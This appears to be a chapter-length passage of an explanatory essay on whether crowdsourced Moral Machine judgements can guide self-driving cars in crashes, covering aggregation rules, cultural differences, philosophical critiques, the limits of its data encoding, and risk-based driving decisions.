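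The researchers picked options that the countries disagreed about because the models' preferences were typically very similar when options were random. The choice of rule would therefore matter less in ordinary scenarios than the experiment suggests. All proportional rules also give people an incentive to misreport their preferences.

Proportionality also seems harder to justify for crashes than for some of the paper's other examples, such as hiring. If a fifth of a university department works on one topic, it makes sense for one in five new hires to work on it too. But under a proportional rule, whether a car spares a child or an adult could depend on which voters lost the previous dispute, and the people in the road would have good reason to call that arbitrary.

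*Algorithmic Impact* proposes a different protection, a minimum benefit for each person. It measures benefit relative to a coin toss. If someone values one outcome 2 points more than the other, and the model chooses that outcome 80 per cent of the time, the person's benefit is 2 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.6. Someone who values the same outcome 1 point less than the other loses 0.3. A designer can maximise the total benefit while keeping each person's benefit at or above the minimum. This in effect gives extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it.

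A high floor can limit how much people benefit. If two people have exactly opposite weights, one person's gain is always the other's loss, so a floor of zero leaves both with no benefit. The researchers found that people in the Moral Machine data disagree about the direction of their preferences, while people in data on kidney allocation and food donations mostly agreed on the direction and differed in how strongly they felt. A strict floor is therefore likely to reduce benefits more in crash dilemmas.

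*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* gives minorities a veto. The aim is to find policies society could consent to, rather than the best one, so there may be several or none. In the basic version, a group with 30 per cent of the voters can block a policy if every member disapproves of it and prefers more than 70 per cent of the alternatives. This can let through policies that hardly anyone likes, as long as the opponents don't agree on what would be better. A stricter version divides the number of objectors by the number of people who approve, so a group of 30 facing 70 supporters can block about 43 per cent of the options rather than 30 per cent. It also requires at least half the voters to approve of a policy.

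The researchers tested these rules on 60 sets of 100 randomly generated crash policies, with models of 137 countries as the voters. The basic veto accepted at least one policy without majority support in all 60 sets. But every set also contained at least one policy that all 137 models approved. This gives only limited support for a common rule, because the approvals depended on the researchers' assumptions about how highly a model must score a policy to approve it, and many people in a country could reject a policy that its model approves.

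All these protections depend on knowing who wants what, and the Moral Machine data are weakest on this point. Random errors in individual models can cancel out in an average, but a floor or a veto for a particular person depends on the accuracy of that person's model. In *Algorithmic Impact*, models fitted separately to 200 unusually active visitors predicted only 60.1 per cent of their held-out choices, when guessing would get about half right. Those models used only the character counts and ignored the crossing signal, so better ones are possible, but these results are weak evidence for granting someone a veto.

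### Three clusters of countries

Modelling countries instead of individuals gives each model far more data and shows how countries differ. Awad and colleagues calculated the nine average effects separately for 130 countries with at least 100 respondents each, then grouped countries with similar results into three clusters. The Western cluster includes North America and many European countries. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin American countries, France, and some places with historical ties to France.

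The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster than in the other two, and strongest in the Southern one. The preference for high-status characters followed the same pattern. Southern countries had a much weaker preference for humans over pets. All three clusters had similar preferences for pedestrians over passengers and for people crossing legally.

Most of these differences are in strength, so the clusters would often agree when only one feature matters, but they are more likely to disagree when features conflict. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Southern weights are 2 for being a child and 1 for crossing legally, while the Eastern weights are 0.5 and 1. If a child is crossing illegally and an old man legally, the Southern weights favor sparing the child and the Eastern weights favor sparing the old man. The average weights are 1.25 for being a child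 and 1 for crossing legally, so a worldwide rule based on them would spare the child even in countries where most people would spare the old man.

Separate rules for each region would avoid this, but a car would then treat the same crash differently after crossing a border. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest summarising the voters with several models instead of one, but leave open how to combine those models into a decision.

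A worldwide average also requires deciding how much each person's answers count. Counting every visitor equally gives the most influence to countries where the website was popular, while counting every country equally gives a person in a small country far more influence than a person in a large one. Neither choice follows from the data. Awad and colleagues were somewhat encouraged by the broad agreement within regions, but each cluster's preferences are an average of national averages, and every country has residents whose preferences are closer to another cluster's.

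### From what people choose to what a car ought to do

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* that even if someone solved these problems and found a fair average of everyone's preferences, that average could not serve as a system of ethics. They mainly criticise Delphi, the system that learned from the public's judgements of short descriptions, but they see a similar ambition in the Moral Machine.

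Their argument begins with the gap between "is" and "ought". The output "this is wrong" is a normative claim, because it ranks some actions as better than others. If its only basis is a survey of people's judgements, the machine's designers have treated the average opinion as correct without giving a reason. This applies even more clearly to a self-driving car, which would act on the ranking.

Talat and colleagues contrast morality with a well-known contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox, and the average guess was very close to the true weight. Averaging made sense because the ox had a weight that anyone could check with a scale. They argue that moral questions have no comparable answer to check. A survey researcher expects conflicting moral judgements and can report them all, but a system that must say what to do cannot follow every one.

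The average can also be badly wrong. According to Talat and colleagues, most people in parts of Europe hold discriminatory views about Roma, and a model trained on public opinion could inherit them. Slavery was once widely accepted too, and that changed because people argued against it. But a model trained on existing judgements records opinion at one moment and gives nobody a chance to argue back, which Talat and colleagues call "populism without democracy".

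Noothigattu and colleagues propose the average preference as a fallback for cases that no agreed principle settles, and they want to add ethical and legal principles to the system over time. They do not claim that popular choices are right because they are popular, but they still assume, without saying so, that a car should do what people on average prefer in those cases. This is a normative claim, and no number of survey answers can establish it. Someone could defend it by arguing that the public is likely to be right or that it is entitled to decide. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, examine both defences and reject them.

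### When a crowd is more reliable than its members

The usual argument that crowds are likely to be right is the Condorcet jury theorem. Suppose each voter independently has a probability p of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. If p is more than one half, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its reliability approaches certainty as the group grows. With p = 0.6, a majority of three is right with probability

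0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648,

and a majority of 101 is right about 98 per cent of the time.

The theorem also works in reverse, so when individuals are more often wrong than right, a larger group is more likely to reach the wrong answer. With p = 0.4, the majority in a group of three is right 35 per cent of the time, and in a group of 101 only about 2 per cent. The theorem therefore helps only if individuals are more often right than wrong on the question at hand, and we cannot use it to find out whether they are.

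Schuster and Kilov explain why the argument succeeds for other machine-learning tasks. People who label photographs are usually right about clear pictures, so a system can learn a face from clear images and then recognise it in blurry ones. Researchers can test the system on blurry photographs of people whose identity they know. If it recognises Barack Obama but not the former Australian prime minister Kevin Rudd, they know which faces they can trust it to recognise.

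The Moral Machine lacks both advantages. Its scenarios often combine several conflicting considerations, so they are not the clear cases on which ordinary people are most reliable. There is also no independent way to find out who is right. When two doctors disagree about a mole, a biopsy can settle it, but nothing similar exists for a choice between a boy and an old man. Asking experts doesn't solve the problem, because moral philosophers also disagree, and people disagree about who counts as a moral expert.

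Shared errors are a greater danger than random ones. Schuster and Kilov imagine a society where most people wrongly favour the young, perhaps because their culture glorifies youth or values people for their future economic output. A model trained on that society's answers would learn the mistake. They claim only that a person can reasonably think favouring the young is wrong. Such a person has no reason to accept the model's answer, however many people contributed to it.

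This limits the hope that errors will cancel out. Noothigattu and colleagues quote an earlier paper's suggestion that combining many people's views could wash out "idiosyncratic moral mistakes". Averaging the answers of 1.3 million people may well remove careless clicks and personal quirks, but it will not remove a prejudice that most of them share. The self-selected visitors to the Moral Machine also resembled one another, which made them more likely to make the same mistakes and broke the theorem's assumption that answers are independent.

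The argument does not show that crowds are unreliable about every moral question. Few people would object to Moral Machine respondents' preference for saving humans over pets. But anyone who trusts that result probably does so because they already have reasons to put people first, and the survey adds little to those reasons.

### Whether the answers amount to a vote

People often accept an election result they disagree with, because they think the procedure was fair. If answers to the Moral Machine were like votes, a car could follow them even if nobody knew whether they were morally correct. Several supporters of crowdsourcing value it for this political reason.

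Schuster and Kilov argue that the comparison with a referendum fails. In a referendum, people know the proposal, have time to debate it, and can see how their votes affect the result. People who judge individual scenarios have no proposal to consider. The policy emerges only after training, and they can't tell how their answers shaped it. Their example is whether patients with a history of substance abuse should wait longer for a donor organ. People who disagreed with the resulting policy would have a reason to accept it if it had won a referendum, but much less reason if software had extracted it from thousands of judgements about individual patients.

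Part of this objection depends on how complex the model is. Schuster and Kilov have in mind algorithms too complex for anyone to fully understand, but the averaged model of Noothigattu and colleagues has only 23 weights. A government could publish them, explain what each one does, hold a debate and put the list to a vote. The survey would then have helped to draft the policy, and the vote would make it legitimate. The survey answers alone can't do that, because the visitors were never asked to approve a policy and most of the people the cars would affect did not take part.

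### The young, the old and Rule 9

The German ethics commission reached its conclusions through deliberation and published 20 rules for automated driving in 2017. For unavoidable accidents, Rule 9 strictly prohibits any distinction based on personal features, such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, although programming that generally reduces the number of injuries may be justifiable. Under the same rule, people involved in creating the risk must not sacrifice those who are not.

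Rule 9 bans distinctions by age, but the Moral Machine respondents strongly preferred to spare the young, so averaging their weights produces a model that breaks the rule. A proportional rule would also break Rule 9, though less often. Rule 9 also forbids acting on the respondents' weaker preferences for sparing women and fit people.

Noothigattu and colleagues' system applies legal constraints before the vote, so it can accommodate a ban on weighing lives by personal characteristics. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving contains such a ban. Under a law like that, a carmaker could use public preferences only to decide what the law leaves open.

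The conflict does not prove that the commission is right and the public wrong. A small body of experts can be mistaken, and the commission's members would have to defend Rule 9 with reasons, just as anyone who wanted cars to spare children would. It is also uncertain whether the public rejects the rule. In the surveys by Bigman and Gray and by Paulo and colleagues, support for treating young and old equally varied widely with the wording of the third option, so anyone who wants to follow public opinion about age must first decide which question measures it.

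Awad and colleagues discuss the clash in their original article. They argue that a government that gives children no special protection should be ready to explain why, and should expect a backlash the first time a car sacrifices a child. They think the data can inform policy, but they do not conclude that policymakers should follow the public. Schuster and Kilov likewise report that the Moral Machine's creators see it as a tool for gathering public input.

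This is a good answer to the charge that the survey confuses what people prefer with what is right. A government can learn from a survey that a rule will be unpopular without treating the survey as a moral authority. But the answer does not fully cover the voting system. Awad, Dsouza and Rahwan worked on both projects, and according to the paper on the voting system, the data can serve "not just to understand people, but also to automate decisions". If a car chooses whom to hit by adding up averaged weights, the survey responses determine the outcome in every case that the law leaves open.

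## Moral distinctions the data cannot express

Averages, vetoes and proportional rules all work with the features in the data file, so they can't reflect a distinction that the file doesn't record. For example, the two best-known trolley cases, Switch and Footbridge, have identical rows in the Moral Machine's format. In both cases, the row for doing nothing has 0 for intervention and 5 under "man", and the row for acting has 1 for intervention and 1 under "man", whether the act is throwing the switch or pushing the man.

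### Two cases, one encoding

The consequence follows in five steps:

1. A model receives the encoding of a scenario and nothing else. If E(s) is the encoding of scenario s, the model's prediction is f(E(s)), where f is whatever function it learned in training.
2. Switch and Footbridge have the same encoding, so E(Switch) = E(Footbridge).
3. The model's prediction for Switch is therefore the same as its prediction for Footbridge, whatever f is.
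4. People judge the two cases differently.
5. Every model trained on this encoding must therefore be wrong about at least one of them.

The argument applies to both additive models and transformers, however many rows the dataset has. Suppose 81 per cent of people accept the sacrifice in Switch and 51 per cent accept it in Footbridge, with equal numbers answering each. The best single prediction for both is the average, 66 per cent, which is 15 points too low for Switch and 15 points too high for Footbridge. Collecting more answers only brings the model's prediction closer to 66 per cent.

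The usual tests would not reveal the error. A majority accepts the sacrifice in each case, so a model that could tell the cases apart would still predict "sacrifice" every time, with the same 66 per cent accuracy. Comparing predicted with actual shares doesn't help either, because 66 per cent of all the answers are for the sacrifice. To find the error, a researcher has to know which case each answer belongs to, and the file doesn't record that.

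Thomson's version of Footbridge involves a very large man, and the Moral Machine does have a column for large men. A model could use that column to tell Footbridge from Switch, but it would wrongly learn that people are reluctant to sacrifice large men, and would apply this to a large man on the side track in Switch. *Pushing Moral Buttons* (Greene, Cushman and colleagues, 2009) avoids this problem by using a workman with a heavy backpack.

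### Three classic cases in 42 countries

The figures of 81 and 51 per cent come from the Moral Machine website. In June 2017 its makers added a Classic mode consisting of the Switch, Loop and Footbridge cases, with no self-driving cars. Visitors saw these cases in random order, each with the question "What should the man in blue do?" *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) analysed the answers of 70,000 people who had completed all three, and included only countries with at least 200 such people.

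Averaged across countries, 81 per cent accepted the sacrifice in Switch, 72 per cent in Loop and 51 per cent in Footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries. The gap between Switch and Loop was similar across the countries with large samples, but the gap between Loop and Footbridge varied much more. This suggests that culture strongly influences judgements about Footbridge.

Countries also differed in how readily people accepted any of the sacrifices. Awad and colleagues linked this to relational mobility, which is how easily people in a society can form new relationships and leave old ones. Across 23 countries, its correlation with accepting the sacrifice was 0.67 for Switch, 0.56 for Loop and 0.64 for Footbridge. Their explanation draws on earlier experiments in which people trusted someone less for endorsing such sacrifices. Losing a friend is worse where new friends are hard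 to find, so people there may avoid expressing the unpopular view, or even holding it. If so, some answers depend on what a choice reveals about the person choosing, which a list of victims can't show.

The evidence for this explanation is only correlational. The link remained when the researchers controlled for individualism, religiosity and national income. However, it came mostly from Asian countries, and the reported significance levels correspond to only six of them. The researchers also acknowledge that the effect could have gone the other way, since people who compete for new friends also have a reason to seem trustworthy.

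The sample was skewed much like that of the car scenarios. Of the roughly 20,000 people who completed an optional survey, 75 per cent were men and 75 per cent were younger than 32. Awad and colleagues think this skew may help explain why about half of respondents would push the man. However, *Small-scale utilitarianism* also reports high acceptance among a horticultural population in Nicaragua.

Awad and colleagues argue that an order shared by so many countries probably reflects basic cognitive processes, not cultural norms. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* notes that they offer no evidence for this inference. The same-encoding argument holds whether or not they are right, because it requires only that people judge the cases differently.

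### Five missing or half-recorded distinctions

In each pair below, the same number of people die in both cases.

| Distinction | First case | Second case | Moral Machine file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means or side effect | A car swerves away from five people and kills one man in another lane | The other lane curves back towards the five, and the car stops only because it hits the man | omits it |
| Personal force | A bystander opens a trapdoor to drop a man in front of a trolley | The bystander pushes him with a pole | omits it |
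| Doing or allowing | A trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander turns it onto one | A trolley is heading for one person, and a bystander who could turn it onto five leaves it alone | weak proxy (staying or swerving) |
| Consent | A car hits a barrier to save five people, killing a passenger who agreed to this beforehand | The passenger never agreed | omits it |
| Special obligations | A driver saves five strangers by hitting another stranger | The driver saves them by hitting the driver's own child | omits it |

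In the Moral Machine, nobody's death helps to save anyone else. Swerving would save the first group even if the other lane were empty. Every death is therefore a side effect, so the answers cannot show how much it matters to people whether a death is a side effect or a means of saving others.

The size of the effect varies between experiments. Greene and colleagues compared Loop with a version in which a heavy weight behind the man stops the trolley, so that stopping it no longer depends on hitting him. People rated the two about equally acceptable. Earlier studies had found a difference, which Greene and colleagues attribute to wording, because the text described the man as a "heavy object" only in Loop.

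The philosopher Peter Railton devised a pair of scenarios in which the agent makes almost the same gesture. In Wave, you wave five workers off the track, and another worker sees you, steps onto it and dies. In Beckon, you beckon a large man onto the track, and his body stops the trolley. Railton found that people endorsed waving but not beckoning. If a roommate had beckoned, 79 per cent would trust them less, but if the roommate had waved, 68 per cent would not change their trust. In *To beckon or not to beckon*, McHugh, Francis and colleagues (2024) identified a confound that had probably influenced these results. They repeated the study with better-controlled materials and larger samples, and found that people's judgements depended both on whether the harm was a means or a side effect and on personal force.

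Greene and colleagues say that an agent uses personal force when the force that hits the victim comes from the agent's own muscles. Pushing with a pole counts, but firing a gun doesn't, because an explosion drives the bullet. They gave people one of four versions of Footbridge, in which the agent pushes the man by hand, pushes him with a pole, or opens a trapdoor with a switch either beside him or far away. Comparing the hand with the pole isolates touch, comparing the two switches isolates distance, and comparing the pole with the nearby switch isolates personal force. Only personal force made a significant difference to people's judgments.

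The result was similar in a story where someone can save five drowning swimmers only by getting a passenger off a speedboat, and the passenger can't swim. On a scale from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (obligatory), people rated pushing the passenger by hand at 2.28 and with an oar at 2.33. They gave a higher rating, 3.3, to accelerating so that the passenger fell off.

Personal force comes from the agent's own muscles, so leaving it out may do little harm in a model of car crashes. But a car can still kill more or less directly. *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* describes a driver who swerves and hits an old lady in one version, and hits a scaffold that collapses on her in the other. Based on earlier research, the paper predicts that people will find swerving more appropriate in the scaffold version. The Moral Machine dataset would record both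 versions the same way, as a swerve that kills one old woman.

The stay-or-swerve column partly captures the distinction between doing and allowing harm, but it would record 0 for staying and 1 for swerving whether the person choosing is a bystander or the driver. A bystander who leaves the switch alone lets five people die, whereas Foot's driver kills someone on either track. The Moral Machine's car is more like the driver, which could explain why respondents had only a weak preference for staying on course. So that result is poor evidence that people see little difference between killing and letting die.

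Consent matters to any explanation based on rights, such as Thomson's, because people can waive their rights. If the man on the footbridge begs to be pushed because he can't climb the railing alone, it is much less clear that pushing him wrongs him. The file doesn't record what anyone agreed to. Its passenger column is a poor substitute, since passengers who accept the ordinary risks of a journey have not agreed to die for pedestrians, and passengers who are babies have not agreed to anything.

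The Moral Machine gives its characters no personal ties to the respondent, whereas Hammond and Belle's small survey included a best friend and the respondent's family. *Latent Fairness in Adults' Relationship-Based Moral Judgments* compares how far participants protected the lone person with how well they knew that person. The two measures were closer together in Footbridge than in the trolley dilemma for relatives and best friends, but further apart for strangers, as we would expect if people are reluctant to push even someone they don't know. The importance of a relationship therefore seems to depend partly on how the person would die. It may also depend on culture, since *Do Social Relationships Influence Moral Judgment?* describes closeness and status as the basic dimensions of a person's duties in Confucian culture.

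### Mikhail's act trees

The legal scholar John Mikhail's theory of what people notice in these cases, set out in *Universal moral grammar* (2007), compares moral judgement with language. People can tell whether a sentence is grammatical without being able to state the rule, and Mikhail thinks they apply moral rules in the same way. One participant who judged two trolley cases differently could say only, "I just chose my gut response".

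In this theory, people are intuitive lawyers. They turn a story into a description of acts, causes and intentions, then apply the doctrine of double effect and a prohibition on intentional battery, which in law is roughly harmful contact without consent.

Slides by Mikhail (2017), in *Machine Learning and Human Cognition*, draw these descriptions as act trees, which give each event a time and a role. Simplified, the two cases look like this, where the agent acts at time 0 and n, o and p are the intervals that follow:

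| Event | Switch | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| Agent throws the switch, or throws the man | 0, means | 0, means |
| Trolley turns | n, means | does not happen |
| Trolley hits the man | n + o, side effect | n, means |
| The five are safe | n, end | n + o, end |
| The man dies | n + o + p, side effect | n + p, side effect |

In Switch, the five are safe before the trolley reaches the man, whereas in Footbridge the trolley has to hit him first. Even in Footbridge, his death is a side effect, because the agent needs his body to stop the trolley but does not need him to die. Greene and colleagues mention the objection that someone who pushes the man intends only to use his body and foresees the harm without intending it. On Mikhail's account, this objection fails because the collision is itself a battery, and the agent intends it.

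A table with one row per outcome suits such a description poorly because some cases contain more events than others. A dataset could instead use one table for events and another for the causal links between them. Each event would need a time, the agent, the person affected, whether that person consented, and whether the agent used personal force. Each link would show which event caused which. Each case would also need the agent's aim and any relationships between the people.

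The links for the two cases would be:

- Switch: throw switch → trolley turns → the five are safe; trolley turns → trolley hits man → man dies
- Footbridge: push man → trolley hits man → the five are safe; trolley hits man → man dies

A program could then work out whether the collision is a means by checking whether it lies on the path from the agent's act to the agent's aim. It does in Footbridge and Loop but not in Switch, so the program would classify Loop correctly without anyone labelling it. The classification alone doesn't predict people's answers, though, because far more people accept the sacrifice in Loop than in Footbridge.

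Levine, Leslie and Mikhail (2018), in *The Mental Representation of Human Action*, tested act trees experimentally and concluded that the trees capture people's representations of actions better than an alternative approach does. They suggest the trees could be useful in computer science and artificial intelligence. Some of their findings surprised them, and three of their six studies explore possible explanations.

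The theory also does not easily explain some results. The lecture notes *A Linguistic Analogy* point out that people's judgements of two dilemmas sometimes depend on which one they see first, although each dilemma's structure stays the same. Greene and colleagues argue that personal force fits badly with a theory in which people judge as a legal system would. They suggest that the mind may instead monitor plans of action and reject those that achieve harm through muscular force. Researchers could test either theory with a dataset that records events and links, but not with the Moral Machine's columns.

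### Adding more columns

Flat data can distinguish Switch from Footbridge without trees. A single extra column, with 1 if the harm is a means and 0 if it is a side effect, would give the two cases different encodings. The same-encoding argument therefore rules out only particular lists of columns, and more columns can always be added.

*Moral judgment reloaded* describes a set of dilemmas that vary in four ways: whether the harm is personal, whether the agent benefits, whether the victim would have died anyway, and whether the harm is a means. All four affected participants' choices. Participants were more willing to sacrifice someone to save their own life than to save only other people, and more willing if the victim would have died anyway. The Moral Machine varies neither of these two factors, because its respondents are onlookers and each group survives under one of the two options.

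Filling in the new columns is harder than counting men and dogs. In one of Greene and colleagues' cases, a workman is blocking a narrow footbridge, and Joe must get past him to reach a switch that will save five people. Joe pushes him out of the way, and the workman falls to his death. Greene and colleagues coded the harm as a means because Joe had to push. They admit that the harm itself was, strictly speaking, unnecessary, because the fall did nothing to save the five. Another coder could reasonably enter "side effect", and a model trained on that label would learn a different rule.

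Researchers also disagree about which columns to add. Besides personal force, psychologists have proposed physical contact, whether the agent redirects an existing threat, and whether the agent acts on the victim or on the threat. Thomson's explanation would need a column for whether the means violate someone's rights. A coder filling in that column would have to settle much of the moral question that the model was supposed to learn from the public.

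Collecting enough answers would be fairly easy. Five yes-or-no columns have 32 combinations. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap like the one between Switch and Loop (81 against 72 per cent), a researcher needs about 340 answers per case. One story in 32 versions would need about 11,000 answers. The Moral Machine collected that many in under four hours on average.

Writing the cases is harder, because turning a side effect into a means requires a different chain of events. Some combinations hardly make sense, such as using personal force on someone by doing nothing. Each combination also needs several stories, or a model may learn something specific to trolleys. Crossing 32 versions with the Moral Machine's existing scenarios would produce more than 800 million scenarios, far too many to ask about individually. If every column had a fixed weight, a well-chosen sample would be enough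 to estimate the weights and predict the answers to the rest.

### When a feature's weight depends on the case

Greene and colleagues reanalysed ratings of 19 dilemmas from an earlier study to test whether personal force has the same effect in every type of case. The right-hand column below shows the closest fit for a model that gives one fixed weight to personal force and another to harm as a means, with the four types of case counted equally.

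| Type of harm | Average rating | Fixed-weight prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Means, with personal force | 2.92 | 3.16 |
| Means, without personal force | 3.58 | 3.35 |
| Side effect, with personal force | 4.53 | 4.30 |
| Side effect, without personal force | 4.25 | 4.49 |

The model has to subtract 0.19 for personal force in every case. In the actual ratings, personal force lowered acceptability by 0.66 when the harm was a means and had no significant effect when it was a side effect. Adding a column for cases that combine harm as a means with personal force would correct the predictions.

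The weight on that column might vary between cultures. *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (Bago, Kovacs and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiments in 45 countries. Personal force lowered acceptability in the Eastern, Southern and Western groups of countries, but the evidence that it matters more when the harm is intended was strong only in the Western group. These results exclude 80.6 per cent of the 27,502 participants, many because they already knew such dilemmas. When the analysis included participants familiar with the dilemmas, the evidence was also strong in the Southern group but remained inconclusive in the Eastern group.

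Moral particularists, of whom the philosopher Jonathan Dancy is the best known, think it is normal for a feature that counts against an action in one case to count for nothing in another, or even in the action's favour. Pleasure is usually a reason in favour of an action, but a torturer's pleasure makes the torture worse. If particularists are right, a model that gives each feature a fixed weight will be wrong about some cases even if it includes every feature.

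In Bus, another of Railton's cases, a suicide bomber is running towards a crowded bus, and you can push a large man onto him. The bomb will then kill the two of them instead of the bomber and five passengers. Pushing the man combines personal force with using him as a means, the combination that people rated worst in the 19 dilemmas. Yet Railton found that responses to Bus were more like those to Switch than those to Footbridge. A model with the combined column would probably get Bus wrong. Its designers could add a column for terrorist attacks, but the next unusual case might require another.

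Generalists, who think that morality follows general principles, can answer that the changes in weight follow rules, such as "personal force matters only when the harm is intended." A neural network can learn this rule without a special column, so particularism is a stronger objection to fixed weights than to flat data. But a network can respond to context only if its input includes it. If the columns record force, means and the number of deaths, but nothing about the attack, the encodings of Bus and Footbridge differ only in the death of the bomber, who dies whatever the agent does. If the data also leave out people who die either way, the two cases have the same encoding.

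Experiments measure people's judgements, so they can't settle whether particularism, which is a claim about moral reasons, is true. They can show how often new cases require new columns in the data. For the car scenarios, the extra features that Agrawal and colleagues added improved accuracy only slightly. Fixed weights therefore work fairly well for those scenarios, but the manner of death hardly varies in them.

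Researchers can also give a model the story in words. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) reports tests of a language model on 15 trolley cases that vary the mechanism and 16 that vary the kinds of people involved. Text can capture the difference between Switch and Footbridge without anyone choosing columns, but two descriptions of the same event also become different inputs. If Greene and colleagues are right about the earlier Loop experiments, calling a man a "heavy object" made people less willing to sacrifice him. A model trained on those answers could learn to respond to the phrase and miss the difference between a means and a side effect.

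## What real decisions contain that the scenarios leave out

Moral Machine scenarios would describe an unusual kind of decision even if the data recorded how each person came to die, because the respondent knows exactly who is in the road and who will die. Awad and colleagues admit that this certainty is technologically unrealistic, and say they needed it to keep the project manageable. The scenarios also leave out relationships between respondents and victims. Their earlier work had found that these relationships made little difference to people's preferences, but it covered only Americans.

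### What every scenario holds fixed

Other simplifications come with the trolley format itself. In *The folly of trolleys*, a Brookings Institution essay, Roff (2018) quotes a list of them by Barbara Fried, a legal scholar who criticised such cases. The person choosing is an individual, not an institution. The victims are identifiable and close by, the act leads directly to the harm, and the choice happens only once. The table below combines Fried's points with the simplifications Awad and colleagues admit, and adds a few more.

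| | In the scenario | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | certain | several possibilities, each with a probability |
| Who is there | known | estimated from sensors |
| Injury | death or nothing | anything from a bruise to death |
| Options | two | many combinations of steering and braking |
| Relationships | none | the car may be carrying its owner's children |
| What came before | the brakes have already failed | earlier choices of speed, distance and route |
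| Repetition | one crash | the same software in thousands of cars |
| What comes after | nothing | investigation, blame, compensation |

A car that cannot be sure who is in front of it may apply a preference that looks clear in the data to the wrong people. Suppose one pedestrian in ten is a child, and the car's software correctly labels 90 per cent of children and 90 per cent of adults. Out of 100 pedestrians, it recognises nine of the ten children but mistakes nine of the 90 adults for children. Half of the 18 people it labels as children are therefore adults. If the car used a weight learned from the Moral Machine's drawings, it would give all 18 a child's priority.

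The scenarios also end at the moment of impact, so nobody has to explain the choice to a victim's family. People disagree about who should answer for the choice. Roff thinks developers bear at most indirect responsibility for what a learning system does, because its actions are too far removed from them. The philosopher Patrick Lin, whose view Roff reports, thinks programmers bear more responsibility than a driver would, because they have time to get the decision right. People might prefer a different rule if they knew they would have to defend it afterwards, but the Moral Machine's answers can't show whether they would.

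### When the smaller group is the wrong one to hit

The simplest way to take both probability and severity into account is to calculate the expected harm of each manoeuvre:

expected harm = Σ (probability of injury × severity),

where the sum covers everyone at risk and severity runs from 0 for no injury to 1 for the worst possible. Here is an invented example.

| | Brake and stay in lane | Swerve |
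|---|---|---|
| People at risk | 3 pedestrians | 1 cyclist |
| Probability of hitting them | 10% | 40% |
| Severity for each person | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Expected harm | 3 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.06 | 1 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 |

Swerving endangers one person instead of three, so a head count favours it, but its expected harm is four times as high. The Moral Machine in effect sets every probability and severity to 1, which leaves only the head count. The ranking also depends on how accurate the estimates are. If the real chance of hitting the pedestrians were above 40 per cent, swerving would be the better choice.

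Minimising expected harm is itself a moral position. Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, compare a one-half chance that one person dies with a one-third chance that two people die. The first has fewer expected deaths (0.5 against 0.67), but the second is less likely to kill anyone. They point out that even utilitarianism doesn't settle which is better, because it is compatible with several ways of evaluating uncertain events. A survey in which every death is certain can't show which option people prefer.

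Researchers were slow to test how the risk of injury affects people's choices. *How does the method change what we measure?*, a 2019 study of traffic dilemmas, noted that no such study had systematically varied the expected severity of a collision or the speed of impact. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch ran four experiments, reported in *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), in which they asked people to program their car to save either its driver or five pedestrians. Most chose the pedestrians, but their choices also depended on the risk of injury.

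Krügel and Uhl dropped the unavoidable crash. They showed each of 1,807 people in Germany a picture of a self-driving car between two other road users and asked them to choose its position from left to right in 99 steps. A collision was very unlikely but would kill everyone involved, and the overall chance of one was lowest with the car exactly in the middle. When each neighbouring car held one passenger, people put the self-driving car almost exactly there. When one neighbouring car held more passengers than the other, people placed the self-driving car farther from it, by about two steps for each unit increase in the ratio of passengers.

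Moving slightly away from the fuller car is sensible for someone who wants to minimise expected deaths. A small shift from the middle hardly changes the total chance of a collision, but it makes hitting the fuller car less likely. A rule that only minimised the chance of a collision would keep the car in the middle however many people were in the cars on either side.

Participants who imagined riding in the self-driving car positioned it in much the same way, although moving it off centre increased their own risk. In a follow-up with 108 people, 92 per cent knew that the middle was safest for the car, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the result. Earlier surveys about unavoidable crashes had found that people wanted to ride in cars that protected them whatever the harm to others. People may be more generous when they face a small risk than when they face certain death, though these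 participants only imagined being passengers and faced no real risk.

### The choice before the dilemma

A car's speed can determine whether there is a dilemma. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 14 metres ahead of a car that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared. From 40 kilometres per hour, the car stops after 13.3 metres and nobody is hurt. From 50, it would need 19 metres, so it hits the pedestrian at about 32 kilometres per hour.

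The important decision here was how fast to drive before the pedestrian appeared. Moral Machine respondents choose only after the brakes have failed, so they can't decide to drive more slowly or service the brakes. A model trained on their answers learns how to select a victim but not how to avoid hitting anyone. Roff cites the philosopher Allen Wood, who makes the same complaint about the original cases. He argues that most people would never face a trolley problem if trolleys were safer, passers-by couldn't reach the switches, and signs kept people off the tracks.

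Preventing crashes also involves trade-offs. Driving more slowly reduces risk but makes journeys longer, and the only way to avoid all risk is not to drive. Engineers therefore have to decide how much risk to accept in exchange for mobility, and that decision applies to every journey, including the great majority in which nothing goes wrong.

### How a driving system chooses a path

According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), Nyholm and Smids objected in a 2016 paper that real driving is a continuous process of managing risk rather than a sudden choice between two known harms. Roff expected self-driving cars to do this with some version of a partially observed Markov decision process, a model for making a series of decisions with incomplete information.

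A car's sensors never give it a complete picture. The system therefore keeps a belief, which is a set of probabilities for the different states the world might be in. A van may be hiding a pedestrian, for example, or the car ahead may be about to turn. A policy tells the system what to do given each belief. After every action, the system takes in new observations, updates its belief and chooses again. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward,

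E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. This expected total, calculated from a given starting point, is called the value function.

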